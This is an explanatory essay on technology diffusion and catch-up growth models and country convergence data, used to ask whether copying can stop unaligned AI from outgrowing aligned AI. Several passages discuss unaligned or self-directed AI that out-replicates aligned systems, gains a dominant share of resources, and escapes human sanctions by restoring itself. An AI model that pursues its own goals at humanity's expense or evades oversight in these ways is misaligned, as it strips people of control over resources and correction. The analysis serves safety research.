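# Technology diffusion and catch-up growth as brakes on compounding gaps between aligned and unaligned AI

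## Why a small growth gap matters, and why copying might stop it

Technology diffusion is the spread of methods from their inventors to others. Catch-up growth is the extra growth that a less advanced party gets from adopting those methods. For example, a country that adopts a steelmaking process already used abroad can grow faster than one that has to invent its next improvement. Economists study both mainly to explain why some poor countries close in on rich ones and others do not. Both also matter for AI safety. If AI systems that don't serve human ends improve slightly faster than those that do, the gap between them widens each year, but copying might keep it from widening.

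Productivity is the output a party gets from given inputs, such as the wheat from one field and one year's labour. When it is measured against all inputs together, economists call it total factor productivity. The frontier consists of the most productive methods in use anywhere at a given time. The leader is the more productive of two parties, which may be countries, firms or AI systems, and the laggard is the other. Even the second-best AI developer in the world is a laggard in this sense.

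A leader can be ahead in its level of productivity or in its growth rate. In a level gap, the ratio between the two parties' productivity stays constant, so the leader gets, for example, 20% more from the same inputs every year. A growth gap is a difference in yearly growth rates, and it compounds if nothing offsets it.

### The arithmetic of compounding

Suppose two parties each start with half of all resources, and one party's holdings grow by 2% a year while the other's grow by 3%. With continuous compounding, the faster party holds e^(0.01t) times as much as the slower one after t years, so the slower party's share of the total is 1/(1 + e^(0.01t)). The table compares this growth gap with a level gap, in which both parties grow at the same rate and the leader always produces 20% more than the laggard.

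| Years | Slower party's share, growth gap of one point | Laggard's share of output, constant level gap of 20% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 45% |
| 50 | 38% | 45% |
| 100 | 27% | 45% |
| 200 | 12% | 45% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 45% |

The level gap looks worse at first, but the effect of the growth gap overtakes it in less than twenty years and keeps growing. The shares depend only on the difference between the growth rates, so 20% against 21% gives the same shares as 2% against 3%.

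The slower party still gets richer in this example. At 2% a year its holdings multiply about 55 times in 200 years, and someone who cares only about how well off people are might not mind that its share shrinks. The share matters when the parties want the same finite things (land, energy and, in the very long run, resources beyond the Earth) or when the larger party can impose its will on the smaller.

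One point a year is also a modest gap by the standards of AI forecasts. Paul Christiano, who once ran the language-model alignment team at OpenAI, described a more extreme case in an interview with Daniel Filan (2021). He imagined total output as the sum of what humans can do, growing a couple of percent a year, and what AI can do, growing about 100% a year. AI output soon dominates the total, however small it was at first. At those rates, its share rises from 1% to half in about seven years. Christiano called the assumption that humans and AI can stand in for each other at any task very unrealistic. He was comparing AI with human labour, but the same arithmetic applies to two kinds of AI.

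### Aligned AI and the alignment tax

In the same interview, Christiano defined alignment as the property that an AI "is trying to do what you want it to do". An unaligned AI is trying to do something else. Either kind can be good or bad at its work, because the definition concerns only what the AI is trying to do. Christiano's usual example is an AI that wants a great many paperclips in a world where humans want to flourish. He told Filan that the future is then some compromise between what the AI wants and what humans want, and that the compromise may be a poor one for humans if the AI is much more competent than they are.

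Making an aligned AI may cost more than making an unaligned one, and the EA Forum's entry *alignment tax* uses that term for the additional cost. Wiktionary's entry traces the phrase to an August 2019 talk in which Christiano credited the idea to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. In the worst case described in LessWrong's *alignment tax*, aligning a system destroys all of its performance, so people must choose between an unaligned AI and no benefit from AI. According to the entry, the truth probably lies somewhere between that and no tax.

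Researchers define "alignment tax" in different ways. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) defines it as the capability a model loses when its developers bring it to a fixed safety target. They can express this loss as a drop in performance on a fixed set of tests or as the equivalent amount of training compute. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), which is about building AI systems that follow the law, also includes financial and procedural burdens. It adds that if alignment work improves a system's performance, the developer gets an "alignment subsidy" instead.

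None of these definitions settles whether the tax is a level gap or a growth gap, and almost everything here depends on which it is. If a developer needs 10% more computing power to make each model safe, the tax is a level gap, and the developer stays behind by a fixed proportion. But suppose the safety work delays each round of improvement, so that unaligned AI doubles its productivity every ten months and aligned AI every eleven. After 110 months, unaligned AI has doubled eleven times and aligned AI ten, so unaligned AI is twice as productive. After another 110 months, it is four times as productive.

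*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models a growth gap between aligned and self-directed AI. An aligned instance spends some of its resources on a service to humans, while a self-directed instance puts everything into its own replication. Natural selection favours whichever behaviour gives the highest long-run compounded growth, so alignment starts with a handicap, but it can still win. Instances of one lineage share weights and infrastructure, so they tend to fail together. If humans restore the helpful ones first, some alignment can act as insurance against these failures and make up for the growth it gives up. The insurance loses its value if humans cannot tell helpful systems from self-directed ones, or if AI systems learn to restore themselves.

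*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) reaches a similar condition from a bargaining model. If AI variants that keep more resources spread faster, alignment lasts only while someone reliably sanctions the misaligned variants. The sanctions can come from monitors, from developers who retire those variants, or from customers who leave.

These results come from models and don't establish how large the handicap is in practice. In Lo and Zhao's model, the aligned AI falls behind because of what it gives away, and copying a better technique from its rival would not change how much it gives away. Copying helps when the unaligned AI is ahead because it has found a more productive way of doing something.

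### The strategy-stealing assumption

A well-known argument in AI safety implies that a small amount of unaligned AI need not be a disaster. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano (2019) supposes that unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. Humans might then hope to end up with at least 99% of the resources of the future, provided they can compete as effectively as the AI. The strategy-stealing assumption is that they can: for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that gains about as much. The influence has to be flexible, meaning that people can use it for whatever they later decide they want. The argument also requires the humans to have AI that is aligned with them.

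The claim is that an equally good strategy exists, not that anyone has to steal one. The commenter Wei Dai objected that "assumption" was a misleading word for something people would have to work to bring about. Christiano replied that he meant a premise granted for the sake of argument, so that he could say a given AI design would lead to an acceptable outcome if the premise held.

Christiano credits the reasoning behind the 99% to Jessica Taylor's *strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*. In a unit-sum game, the players' shares of some total are non-negative and add up to one. The game is symmetric if two players who swap actions also swap shares. If the opponents are 1% of the players, the majority can divide itself into 99 blocs, each as large as the opposing one, and have every bloc independently follow the opponents' strategy. By symmetry, all 100 blocs can expect the same share,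 so the majority can expect 99% of the total. It does not need to know in advance which resources will turn out to be valuable, because its blocs make the same bets as the opponents.

In general, a coalition with at least k/(k+1) of the players, for a whole number k, can secure at least k/(k+1) of the total in expectation. For a narrow majority, this guarantee can be less than its share of the players. A coalition with 60% of the players can form only one bloc to match the opposing 40%, so it is guaranteed only half of the total. A reader of the post pointed out that no better general guarantee exists.

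Taylor herself thought the main difficulty was copying. The majority has to know something about its opponents' strategy and adapt it to its own location, since a plan for gathering resources that works in one place may be useless in another. She left open how to infer from an agent's behaviour a general method that others could apply. A later section covers objections about whether humans could use every such method even if they understood it.

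A lasting growth gap breaks the symmetry even if the humans begin with the same strategy. In the example of the 1% and the 99%, an unaligned AI with a level advantage of 20% that grows no faster than everyone else keeps producing about 1.2% of all output, which only slightly weakens the argument. If instead its holdings grow one percentage point a year faster, its share is 7% after 200 years, about half after 460 and more than 99% after a thousand. With the doubling times of ten and eleven months, and holdings that grow in step with productivity, it reaches half in about sixty years. Each of the 99 blocs began as the AI's equal and fell behind without making a mistake, so the assumption has to cover methods of growth as well as methods of competing at a given moment.

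### Why the leading nation is not vastly ahead

If small growth gaps are so destructive, we should see the effects in the world economy. Yudkowsky raised this point in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) while discussing whether one AI project could outrun all the others. Many theories of technological growth assume that knowledge has increasing returns, meaning that what a society already knows helps it learn more. The economy with the most knowledge should then keep pulling further ahead of the next, so these theories need to explain why the leading nation has not done so.

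He answered that knowledge spreads between countries. He compared China, then growing at about 8% a year, with Australia at about 3%. He thought China was growing faster because it was cheaply importing knowledge that others had already produced, so its speed was not evidence that new technology had stopped bringing gains at the frontier.

The comparison illustrates a mechanism but does little to show how common it is. It covers only two countries, and Yudkowsky chose them with some care, passing over Japan because he thought its monetary policy had held back its growth. It also leaves out countries that stayed poor even though the same foreign knowledge was available to them.

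Yudkowsky used human evolution as an example of a case without copying. The ancestors of humans moved further and further ahead of chimpanzees, which never caught up because the genetic changes in one line did not enter the gene pool of the other. He argued that if genes had passed freely between the two lines, hominids would not have pulled far ahead, even if each improvement in the brain had made the next one more valuable.

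AI systems could resemble nations or species in this respect. In 2013, Yudkowsky sketched both extremes. In one, AI designs are so similar that projects freely trade improvements, and a project that falls behind gets higher returns because it has more to copy easily. In the other, designs are so different that a discovery made for one system is of little use to another, and the leading projects keep their research to themselves. He leaned towards the second, mainly because he expected an AI's returns from improving itself to be very large. Developers have since converged on broadly similar large neural networks, so the incompatibility he saw between projects is now weaker evidence for the second extreme.

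Even if AI systems freely traded improvements with each other, he thought, biological humans would tend to be left out, because a human brain can't simply run a new algorithm. To keep up by copying, humans need their aligned AI to do the copying for them. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* returns to growth gaps between countries, this time in economies that AI has greatly accelerated, where trade in goods also matters.

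Copying can also happen without closing the gap. When Filan asked what would happen if others stole a leading firm's AI, Christiano expected something like ordinary industrial espionage, in which the thieves usually remain fairly far behind.

Without copying, a growth gap makes the ratio of the leader's productivity to the laggard's rise without limit. Copying might bring the ratio back to one, although the leader may well keep whatever it gathered in the meantime. It might hold the ratio at some constant above one, so that both parties grow at the same rate but the leader stays ahead. Or it might offset only part of the growth gap. If copying offset half of a one-point growth gap, the slower party in the first example would fall to a 27% share after 200 years instead of 100, and its share would still shrink toward zero. Which of these outcomes occurs depends on how much a laggard's growth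 rises with its distance from the frontier.

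## How copying turns a growth gap into a level gap

The standard model of copying comes from a short paper about education. Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, argued that schooling helps most in work that keeps changing. Their evidence came from American farms, where farmers with more schooling adopted profitable new methods earlier because they could follow the technical journals and tell promising ideas from poor ones. A farmer who got little out of the journals was prudent to wait until a better-educated friend had profited from the method.

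Nelson and Phelps compared the technology in use with the "theoretical level of technology", their term for the level that would be in use if every new technique spread instantly. The theoretical level grows at a steady rate. In the simpler of their two models, the technology in use follows the theoretical level after a fixed delay, which is shorter where people have more education. They thought this unrealistic, since people should adopt faster when the techniques they have not yet adopted would earn them more. So in their other model, the technology in use rises each year by a fixed fraction of its distance from the theoretical level. If the fraction is 5% and the distance is 100 units, the technology in use rises by 5 units that year.

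The adopters in this model invent nothing, but in the long run their technology improves at the same rate as the theoretical level. More education doesn't change that rate and only reduces how far they lag behind. They lag further behind when the theoretical level rises faster.

### A laggard that copies and innovates

The economists Benhabib and Spiegel (2002), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, applied the model to countries. They replaced the theoretical level with the productivity of the leading country and gave each laggard some growth from its own innovation. Let A_m be the leader's productivity and A_i the laggard's. The leader has nobody to copy, so its productivity grows at its own-growth rate, g_m. The laggard's productivity grows at the rate

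g_i + c(A_m/A_i − 1)

where g_i is the laggard's own-growth rate and c is its catch-up rate, the strength with which distance from the leader adds to growth. The bracket measures the leader's proportional lead. It is zero when the two are equal, 0.2 when the leader is 20% more productive and 1 when the leader is twice as productive. Benhabib and Spiegel let both g and c rise with education, but the model is easier to follow with both held constant.

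Suppose g_m is 3%, g_i is 2% and c is 5%, and the two parties start equal. At first there is nothing to copy, so the laggard grows at 2% and the leader pulls ahead by one percentage point a year. After thirteen years the leader is 10% ahead. Copying now adds half a point (5% of 0.10) to the laggard's growth, bringing it to 2.5%, and the lead widens more slowly. At a lead of 20%, copying adds a full point and both parties grow at 3%. If a setback pushed the laggard further behind, copying would add more than a point and the lead would shrink.

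The long-run ratio follows from setting the two growth rates equal, so that g_i + c(A_m/A_i − 1) = g_m. Rearranging gives

A_i/A_m = c/(c + g_m − g_i)

With these numbers the ratio is 5/6, or 83%, so the leader is 20% more productive than the laggard. This is the level gap in the earlier table of shares. Without copying, the two parties' shares would have followed that table's other column.

To see how quickly this happens, write B for the ratio A_i/A_m. The growth rate of B is the laggard's growth rate minus the leader's, and multiplying through by B gives

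dB/dt = c − (c + g_m − g_i)B

The ratio therefore closes a constant fraction of its distance from the long-run value each year, here 6%, so the distance halves in about 12 years (ln 2 divided by 0.06). A laggard that starts level with the leader is at 92% of the leader's level after 12 years and 87.5% after 23.

The long-run ratio reaches one only if g_i equals g_m. Copying can therefore erase a lead that the leader inherited, but not one that the leader keeps renewing by innovating faster. Still, any catch-up rate above zero stops the growth gap from compounding. With c at 0.5%, the laggard settles at a third of the leader's productivity, although a deviation from that ratio takes 46 years to halve. Even a laggard that invents nothing, like the adopters in Nelson and Phelps's model, settles at 62.5% of the leader's productivity if c is 5% and the leader grows at 3%.

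This analysis takes the own-growth rates as given, but they may not be fixed. Benhabib and Spiegel conclude that copying must cost something or inventing must bring some advantage, since otherwise no one would have a reason to pay for innovation. They also consider a laggard that can move its skilled people between copying and inventing. In the simplest version, it should put all of them into copying until the leader's lead falls below g_i/c, then move them all into inventing. With g_i at 2% and c at 5%, the switch comes when the leader is 40% ahead.

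### When copying has a top speed

It seems too easy that any catch-up rate above zero is enough to turn a growth gap into a level gap. This happens because the term in brackets grows without limit as the laggard falls behind, so even a party that copies very slowly eventually falls far enough behind for copying to make up the difference in growth rates. A laggard one-hundredth as productive as the leader would gain 99 times c, which is almost 50 percentage points of extra growth a year even with c at only 0.5%.

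Benhabib and Spiegel therefore also consider a form in which the laggard's productivity grows at the rate

g_i + c(1 − A_i/A_m)

This is the earlier formula with the copying term multiplied by A_i/A_m, so the term is a tenth as large for a laggard with a tenth of the leader's productivity. They call the earlier version exponential and this one logistic, after the S-shaped curve that often describes the spread of an epidemic. Copying might be weaker because methods designed for the leader don't suit a laggard with very different equipment and skills. It still adds more growth the further behind the laggard is, but never more than c.

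If the ratio settles, it settles where the growth rates are equal, which is now at

A_i/A_m = (c + g_i − g_m)/c

With c at 5% this gives 80%, close to the 83% of the exponential form. With c at 0.5% it gives −1, which is impossible for a ratio of productivities. The laggard would have to grow at 3% to keep up, but its own 2% plus the most that copying can add comes to only 2.5%. Copying narrows the growth gap from one percentage point toward half a point, but the laggard still falls further behind forever, and the ratio goes to zero.

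Let x be the growth gap divided by the catch-up rate, c. The exponential form gives a long-run ratio of 1/(1 + x), and the logistic form gives 1 − x. These are nearly the same when x is small. When the growth gap is half the catch-up rate, the exponential form gives 67% and the logistic form gives 50%. When the growth gap equals the catch-up rate, the exponential form leaves the laggard at half the leader's productivity, while in the logistic form the ratio falls toward zero, ever more slowly.

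The next table shows the laggard's productivity as a percentage of the leader's. In every column, the two start with equal productivity, and the own-growth rate is 3% for the leader and 2% for the laggard.

| Years | No copying | Exponential, c = 5% | Logistic, c = 5% | Exponential, c = 0.5% | Logistic, c = 0.5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 61% | 84% | 82% | 65% | 64% |
| 100 | 37% | 83% | 80% | 48% | 44% |
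| 200 | 14% | 83% | 80% | 37% | 23% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 83% | 80% | 33% | 4% |

After fifty years at the low catch-up rate, an observer could hardly tell the two forms apart, even though the laggard's productivity is heading for a stable fraction of the leader's in the exponential form and toward zero relative to the leader's in the logistic. So we learn little about the form of copying from laggards that are still close to the leader, and have to look at those far behind. At a tenth of the leader's productivity, with c at 0.5%, copying adds 4.5 percentage points of growth in the exponential form and 0.45 in the logistic.

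Copying can always stop a growth gap from compounding only if there is no limit to how much growth it can add. The exact shape of the curve matters less. Benhabib and Spiegel also describe an intermediate case, in which copying adds c times the natural logarithm of A_m/A_i. That amount rises slowly as the laggard falls further behind, but it has no upper limit, so the laggard's productivity always stabilises at some fraction of the leader's. With c at 0.5%, that fraction is only about 14%.

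They connect the limit to the cost of copying, using a model by the economists Robert Barro and Xavier Sala-i-Martin in which a laggard pays for each method it copies. If the cost falls toward zero as the laggard drops further behind, there is no limit to how fast it can copy, and the gap always stabilises, as in the exponential form. If the cost falls only to some minimum above zero, the laggard can afford only so many methods a year, which gives the logistic form.

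### The Benhabib–Spiegel test

To find out which form fits countries better, Benhabib and Spiegel estimated a formula that contains both. In it, copying adds

(c/s)(1 − (A_i/A_m)^s)

to a laggard's growth. Setting s to 1 gives the logistic form and setting it to −1 gives the exponential. Copying has a top speed whenever s is above zero. They estimated s from the growth of total factor productivity in 84 countries between 1960 and 1995, with the United States as the leader. They also made each country's own-growth rate and catch-up rate depend on the average schooling of people over 25. If copying has a top speed, a country with too little schooling can't keep up with the leader, and the estimates imply how much schooling is enough.

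The results favoured the logistic form. With schooling measured in 1960, the estimate of s was 2.3 or 3.2, depending on whether the equation included a constant. With schooling averaged over the period, it was about 1.2 either way. In Benhabib and Spiegel's preferred version, a country needed an average of 1.78 years of schooling in 1960 to match American productivity growth. Twenty-seven countries had less, and 22 of them did fall further behind over the next 35 years. The five exceptions were Botswana, India, Indonesia, Pakistan and Syria.

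By 1995 the threshold had risen to 1.95 years, because Americans had more schooling and the estimates imply that this made the United States innovate faster. Most laggards had raised their schooling by much more than the threshold rose. Only Mali, Mozambique, Nepal and Niger were still below it, and none had more than 15% of American productivity.

The sample of 84 countries and the threshold of 1.78 years come from the 2002 draft. The published chapter of the same title (Benhabib and Spiegel, 2005) covers the same period, also favours the logistic form and gives the same 22 out of 27.

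The test gives fairly good evidence that copying weakens with distance, but only suggestive evidence that it has a top speed, because the estimates of s are imprecise. With schooling measured in 1960, Benhabib and Spiegel could rule out values of zero or below only at the 10% level, a looser standard than the usual 5%. With average schooling, they could not rule them out at all. The evidence against the exponential form is stronger, since −1 lies more than two standard errors below all four estimates. The intermediate case, with its slow and unlimited growth, remains possible.

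The 1.78-year threshold is also uncertain. Other versions of the equation put it anywhere from 1.29 to 2.75 years, and one gives no threshold because its estimate of growth from a country's own innovation is slightly negative. Benhabib and Spiegel considered that estimate implausible and relied on the version without the constant.

Benhabib and Spiegel say that the count of 22 out of 27 is not a formal test. They estimated the threshold from the same 35 years of growth that it appears to predict. According to the draft's text, 49 of the 84 countries grew faster than the United States, but its list of growth rates shows only 32 that did and 51 that grew more slowly. By that list, 52% of the laggards above the threshold (29 of 56) also fell behind, compared with 81% of the countries below it. The difference is real, but the threshold does not cleanly separate countries that catch up from countries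 that don't.

A country can fall behind for 35 years without falling behind forever. In either form, a country that starts above its long-run ratio loses ground for a while and then stops. New Zealand and Switzerland both lost ground to the United States over the period, even though they were above the schooling threshold. Some of the 22 countries below the threshold may have been moving toward a low but stable ratio.

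Productivity fell in absolute terms in eight of the 22 countries. Mozambique's fell by about 1.5% a year. Copying only adds to growth, so neither form can produce a decline unless a country's own-growth rate is negative. Slow copying may have contributed to these declines, but it can't fully explain them.

Years of schooling may also be a poor measure of the ability to copy. Messinis and Ahmed (2010), in *Innovation, technology diffusion and poverty traps*, used the Benhabib–Spiegel model to compare measures of human capital in seventy countries between 1970 and 2003. Their own index of the cognitive skills adults use explained technology growth better than existing measures did.

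More recently, Parello and Venturini (2025), in *Knowledge gaps, convergence, and growth*, also find that a country can be too far behind to benefit from the leader's knowledge, but they measure distance by capital per worker instead. In their model, firms in a laggard country must pay to adapt the leader's methods, and the cost rises with the gap. If the gap is very wide, adapting costs more than it earns. Using data on 179 economies from 1950 to 2019, they estimate that countries with less than roughly a quarter of the American level of capital per worker get no benefit from the leader's knowledge, whatever their human capital. Even when the gap is narrow, adapting the very latest methods doesn't pay, so a country can match the leader's growth and remain permanently somewhat poorer.

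### Why a laggard might lose the ability to copy

Benhabib and Spiegel assumed the two forms and asked which fits better. Howitt and Mayer-Foulkes (2004), in *R&D, Implementation and Stagnation*, showed how both could arise from the way a country takes up new methods. Their model divides each economy into many sectors. In every period, an entrepreneur in each sector tries to bring it up to the world frontier. The sector moves all the way to the frontier if the attempt succeeds and stays where it was if it fails.

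Suppose 5% of attempts succeed each year and the frontier grows at 3%. If the success rate stays at 5%, the country settles at 64% of the frontier. At any other constant success rate, it would still settle at some fraction of the frontier above zero. A country further behind succeeds just as often but makes bigger jumps. Economists call this the advantage of backwardness and credit the idea to Alexander Gerschenkron.

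Howitt and Mayer-Foulkes let the rate of success depend on skills. Entrepreneurs need more skill as the frontier advances, because more advanced methods are harder to master. But their actual skill depends on local productivity, because people learn from the technology and teachers around them. The rate of success is therefore proportional to the country's productivity relative to the frontier. At a tenth of the frontier, the jumps are very large but rare, and the two effects offset each other. However far behind the country is, its growth can't rise above a limit set by its schooling, saving and policies. If the frontier grows at 3%, a country with a limit of 5% settles at 41% of the frontier, while one with a limit of 2% falls behind forever and grows at 2% in the long run.

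They used this to explain why the income ratio between the world's richest and poorest groups of countries rose from about 3 in 1820 to 19 in 1998. In their account, organised research and development, which culminated in the industrial laboratories of the late nineteenth century, sped up the frontier by giving countries with enough skills a faster way to innovate. For example, a country whose growth limit is 2% holds steady at about half the frontier's level while the frontier grows at 1%. If the frontier speeds up to 3% and the country lacks the skills for modern research, it falls further behind indefinitely because the frontier now grows faster than the country's limit. This happens even though nothing in the country has got worse and its long-run growth has doubled from 1% to 2%.

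Such a country may have only a limited time to respond, because the skills that research requires rise with the frontier and the country's own skills fall further behind them. It can join the leading group if it raises its schooling soon enough, but if it waits too long, even adopting the leaders' exact policies may not be enough.

Much of this relies on the assumption that skills depend on local productivity. Howitt and Mayer-Foulkes leave out trade and the movement of workers, so their laggards can't hire skilled people from the frontier. A laggard that could hire them would not have to rely on what its own people had learned, and the limit on its growth would be higher.

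Stokey (2012), in *Catching Up and Falling Behind*, also makes copying depend on skills, but people in her model choose how much time to spend acquiring them. How fast new technology flows into a country depends on the country's distance from the frontier, its people's skills relative to the frontier, and barriers such as tariffs, currency controls, poor infrastructure or civil conflict. Technology also decays, by 3% a year in her main simulations. A country that stops importing methods gradually loses the ones it had, so the model allows for absolute declines, which the simpler models can't produce.

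When a country is growing steadily, its skills stay in proportion to its technology. The growth that copying adds is then proportional to B(1 − B), where B is again the country's technology relative to the frontier. Copying adds the most growth at half the frontier level. It adds less closer to the frontier because there is less left to copy, and its contribution shrinks toward zero as a country falls further behind because people lack the skills to copy much. In the logistic form, the extra growth levels off as the gap widens instead of shrinking.

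In Stokey's simulations, copying has to add 4.9% a year for a country to keep pace, including 1.9% to match the frontier's growth and 3% to make up for decay. If copying can't add that much, the country ends up at a minimal level of technology that doesn't grow. If copying can add more, there are two values of B at which the country would keep pace, one above a half and one equally far below. Only the higher one is stable. A country slightly below the lower value copies too slowly to stay there, so it drops further and copies more slowly still. Of two countries with identical policies, one can therefore keep pace while the other stagnates because it started further behind. In the logistic form, by contrast, a laggard's starting point doesn't affect where it ends up.

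Barriers to foreign technology first lower a country's level relative to the frontier and then, past a certain point, its growth rate. With Stokey's numbers, a country with no barriers, which has an index of 1, settles at 94% of the frontier. Raising the index to 4 lowers the long-run position to about 66%, and raising it to 4.4 lowers it to about 54%. Above roughly 4.43, the country can't keep pace with the frontier, wherever it starts. A country just below that limit would look like an ordinary laggard, growing at the same rate as everyone else.

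The model also allows for very fast catch-up. Stokey simulates a country that starts with about a fifth of the frontier's income and no barriers. Its technology rises from 11% of the frontier to 67% in twenty years, but its skills barely change relative to the frontier in that time and take many more decades to catch up. If a country instead raises its barriers from 1 to 3.25, its wage growth at first drops from 1.9% a year to 0.6%. Growth later returns to 1.9%, but wages stay permanently lower than they would have been.

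Stokey concludes that a poor country can't grow in step with the frontier for long. It either catches up to at least half of the frontier level or falls away. Some countries in Benhabib and Spiegel's data don't fit this easily. Between 1960 and 1995, Sri Lanka stayed at 28% of American productivity, Zimbabwe stayed at 21%, and India moved only from 21% to 22%. But these productivity figures don't correspond exactly to technology in Stokey's model. Also, a country close to the lower, unstable position in her model would drift away from it only slowly, so 35 years may be too short to tell.

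## What the convergence of countries shows

Most research on whether poor countries catch up looks at income per person, because the records cover more countries and more years than those for productivity. But a poor country can gain on a rich one in income without copying anything, because an extra machine, building or road adds more to output where capital is scarce. Copying and diminishing returns to capital can both narrow the gaps between countries, but only copying helps a party whose rival has better methods.

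### Diminishing returns to capital

The economists Robert Solow and Trevor Swan modelled the effect of scarce capital in 1956. In their model, a country invests a constant share of its output. Its population grows at rate n and its productivity at rate g, and a fraction δ of its capital wears out each year. To keep its capital in step with its workers and their productivity, the country has to invest a fraction n + g + δ of its capital stock every year. On its long-run path it invests exactly that much. If it has less capital than that, it gets more output from each unit of capital, so it invests more than it needs to and its capital grows faster. The proportional gap between its income and its long-run path then closes at a yearly rate of about

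(1 − α)(n + g + δ)

where α is capital's share of national income.

Suppose α is one third, n is 1%, g is 2% and δ is 3%. The rate is two thirds of 6%, or 4% a year, so half the gap closes in 17 years. A country with 10% too little capital gets about 7% more output from each unit of capital. Its yearly investment is therefore 6.4% of its capital stock instead of 6%, which closes about 0.4 percentage points of the shortfall a year, or 4% of it. The rate falls as α rises and reaches zero when α is 1, a case that matters later for fully automated economies.

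The formula describes how fast a country approaches its own long-run path, which depends on its productivity. A laggard with 80% of the leader's productivity and the same saving rate and population growth will settle at 80% of the leader's income per person once it has built up its capital. If its productivity grows one percentage point a year more slowly than the leader's, its income per person will eventually grow that much more slowly too, however fast capital adjusts.

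Economists therefore distinguish two kinds of convergence. In unconditional convergence, poorer countries grow faster than richer ones, without adjusting for any other differences between them. In conditional convergence, each country approaches a path set by its own saving, schooling, institutions and policies, so a country with a lasting handicap approaches a lower path than the leader's. Barro (2012), in *Convergence and Modernization Revisited*, warned that many countries in sub-Saharan Africa, as well as North Korea, Burma, Bolivia and Venezuela, might not catch up at all unless their institutions and skills improved.

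### The 2% rule

Early evidence seemed to favour unconditional convergence. William Baumol (1986) found that among 16 countries, all later members of the OECD, those that started poorer grew faster between 1870 and 1979. Bradford De Long (1988) objected that Baumol had considered only countries that were rich at the end of the period, so a country that was poor in 1870 could be in the sample only if it had caught up. When De Long instead used 22 countries chosen by their income in 1870, the convergence disappeared.

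Robert Barro and Xavier Sala-i-Martin (1992) found convergence of about 2% a year among American states without adjusting for differences between them. They found about the same rate among 98 countries, but only after adjusting for differences in characteristics such as schooling. Other economists later called this rate the "iron law of convergence". At 2% a year, half of a gap disappears in 35 years and 90% of it in 115. The American South would take about a century to come close to the rest of the country, and Barro forecast similarly slow convergence for East Germany and a reunified Korea.

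His later estimates are close to 2%. For 80 countries since the 1960s, he found a conditional rate of 1.7% a year. For 28 countries with records since the late nineteenth century, he found 2.4%, which he revised to 2.6% in *Convergence and Modernization* (2014).

These rates are about half of what the Solow formula gives with α at one third. The formula gives 2% if α is two thirds, which may be reasonable if capital includes education and skills. But part of the 2% may also come from copying, since a country far behind the frontier has both little capital and many methods left to adopt. A regression of growth on starting income cannot separate the effect of copying from the effect of accumulating capital.

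In *Measuring Convergence and Divergence of Output across Countries*, Battisti, di Vaio and Zeira (2015) used data on output and productivity for 81 countries from 1970 to 2008 to separate the adjustment of capital from the catch-up of productivity. They estimated that as capital adjusts, output per worker closes about 2% of the gap to the level that a country's productivity supports each year, which is the familiar convergence rate. Productivity closes the gap to its own long-run path much faster, at about 9% a year. In many countries, however, that path falls further and further behind the frontier, because those countries eventually take up only part of each advance.

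If the frontier grows at 2% a year and a country takes up 80% of each advance, the country's productivity grows at 1.6% a year in the long run. If it starts level with the frontier, its productivity is 67% of the frontier's after a century, and the ratio keeps falling. Battisti and colleagues conclude that the 2% convergence rule is compatible with countries drifting apart. They assume that the United States represents the frontier and that each country takes up a constant fraction of its advances, so a slow or late catch-up may look like permanent divergence in their 38 years of data.

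Convergence could also come from copying. In the model by Parello and Venturini, returns to capital do not diminish, but laggards can still converge because they absorb the leader's knowledge. So we can't treat the 2% as the rate of catch-up from copying, though copying may account for a good part of it.

### From divergence to slow convergence

Conditional convergence, and whatever copying took place, didn't stop the gap between rich and poor countries from compounding. In *Divergence, Big Time* (1997), quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Convergence, Big Time* (2018), Lant Pritchett estimated that the ratio of incomes between the richest and poorest countries rose about fivefold between 1870 and 1990, which is equivalent to a steady growth gap of 1.3 percentage points a year.

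Manufacturing is an exception. Barro reports that Dani Rodrik (2012) found unconditional convergence in the labour productivity of manufacturing industries across 118 countries in recent decades. Factories that make the same goods often use similar machines and face the same foreign competitors, which may make methods easier to copy and failing to copy them more damaging. But a country's income also depends on its farms, shops and government, so its factories can catch up even if the country does not.

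For whole economies, the pattern changed in the 1990s. In *The New Era of Unconditional Convergence*, Patel, Sandefur and Subramanian (2021) sorted countries into three income groups at the start of each decade and calculated how fast the countries in each group grew over that decade. The table shows average growth in income per person, in percent a year.

| Income group | 1960s | 1970s | 1980s | 1990s | 2000s | 2010s |
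| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| Middle | 3.0 | 2.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 4.7 | 2.8 |
| High | 3.5 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 2.2 |

Rich countries grew fastest in every decade until 2000 and slowest in the two decades after. Most of the change came from faster growth in poorer countries, where incomes also fell less often. Incomes fell in 42% of low-income countries over the 1980s, compared with 16% in each decade after 2000. Patel and colleagues also found that middle-income countries have tended to grow fastest, which roughly matches Stokey's model, where copying helps middle-income countries most.

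Catch-up was still very slow. Across 124 countries between 2000 and 2019, the gap closed at about 0.43% a year, so by their formula it would take about 170 years to halve. Sub-Saharan Africa accounts for much of the slowness. Without it, the rate is about 0.75 percentage points higher.

*Converging to Convergence* (Kremer, Willis and You, 2021) found the same shift from divergence to convergence using a different method. Patel and colleagues measured growth from each starting year up to the latest data, while Kremer and colleagues compared successive ten-year periods. Incomes diverged at 0.5% a year between 1985 and 1995 and converged at 0.7% a year between 2005 and 2015. At the later rate, a gap would take about a century to halve.

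"Converging to Convergence" connects the change to the handicaps behind conditional convergence. Countries' schooling, policies and institutions became more alike after 1985, and of the 20 measures that could be compared over time, 17 converged. Differences in institutions also predicted less of the difference in growth. In the decade after 1985, a country that scored one standard deviation higher on political rights could expect to grow 0.6 percentage points faster a year. For 2005 to 2015, the score predicted almost no difference in growth. On this account, the pull toward each country's own growth path did not get noticeably stronger, but differences between countries no longer offset it as much.

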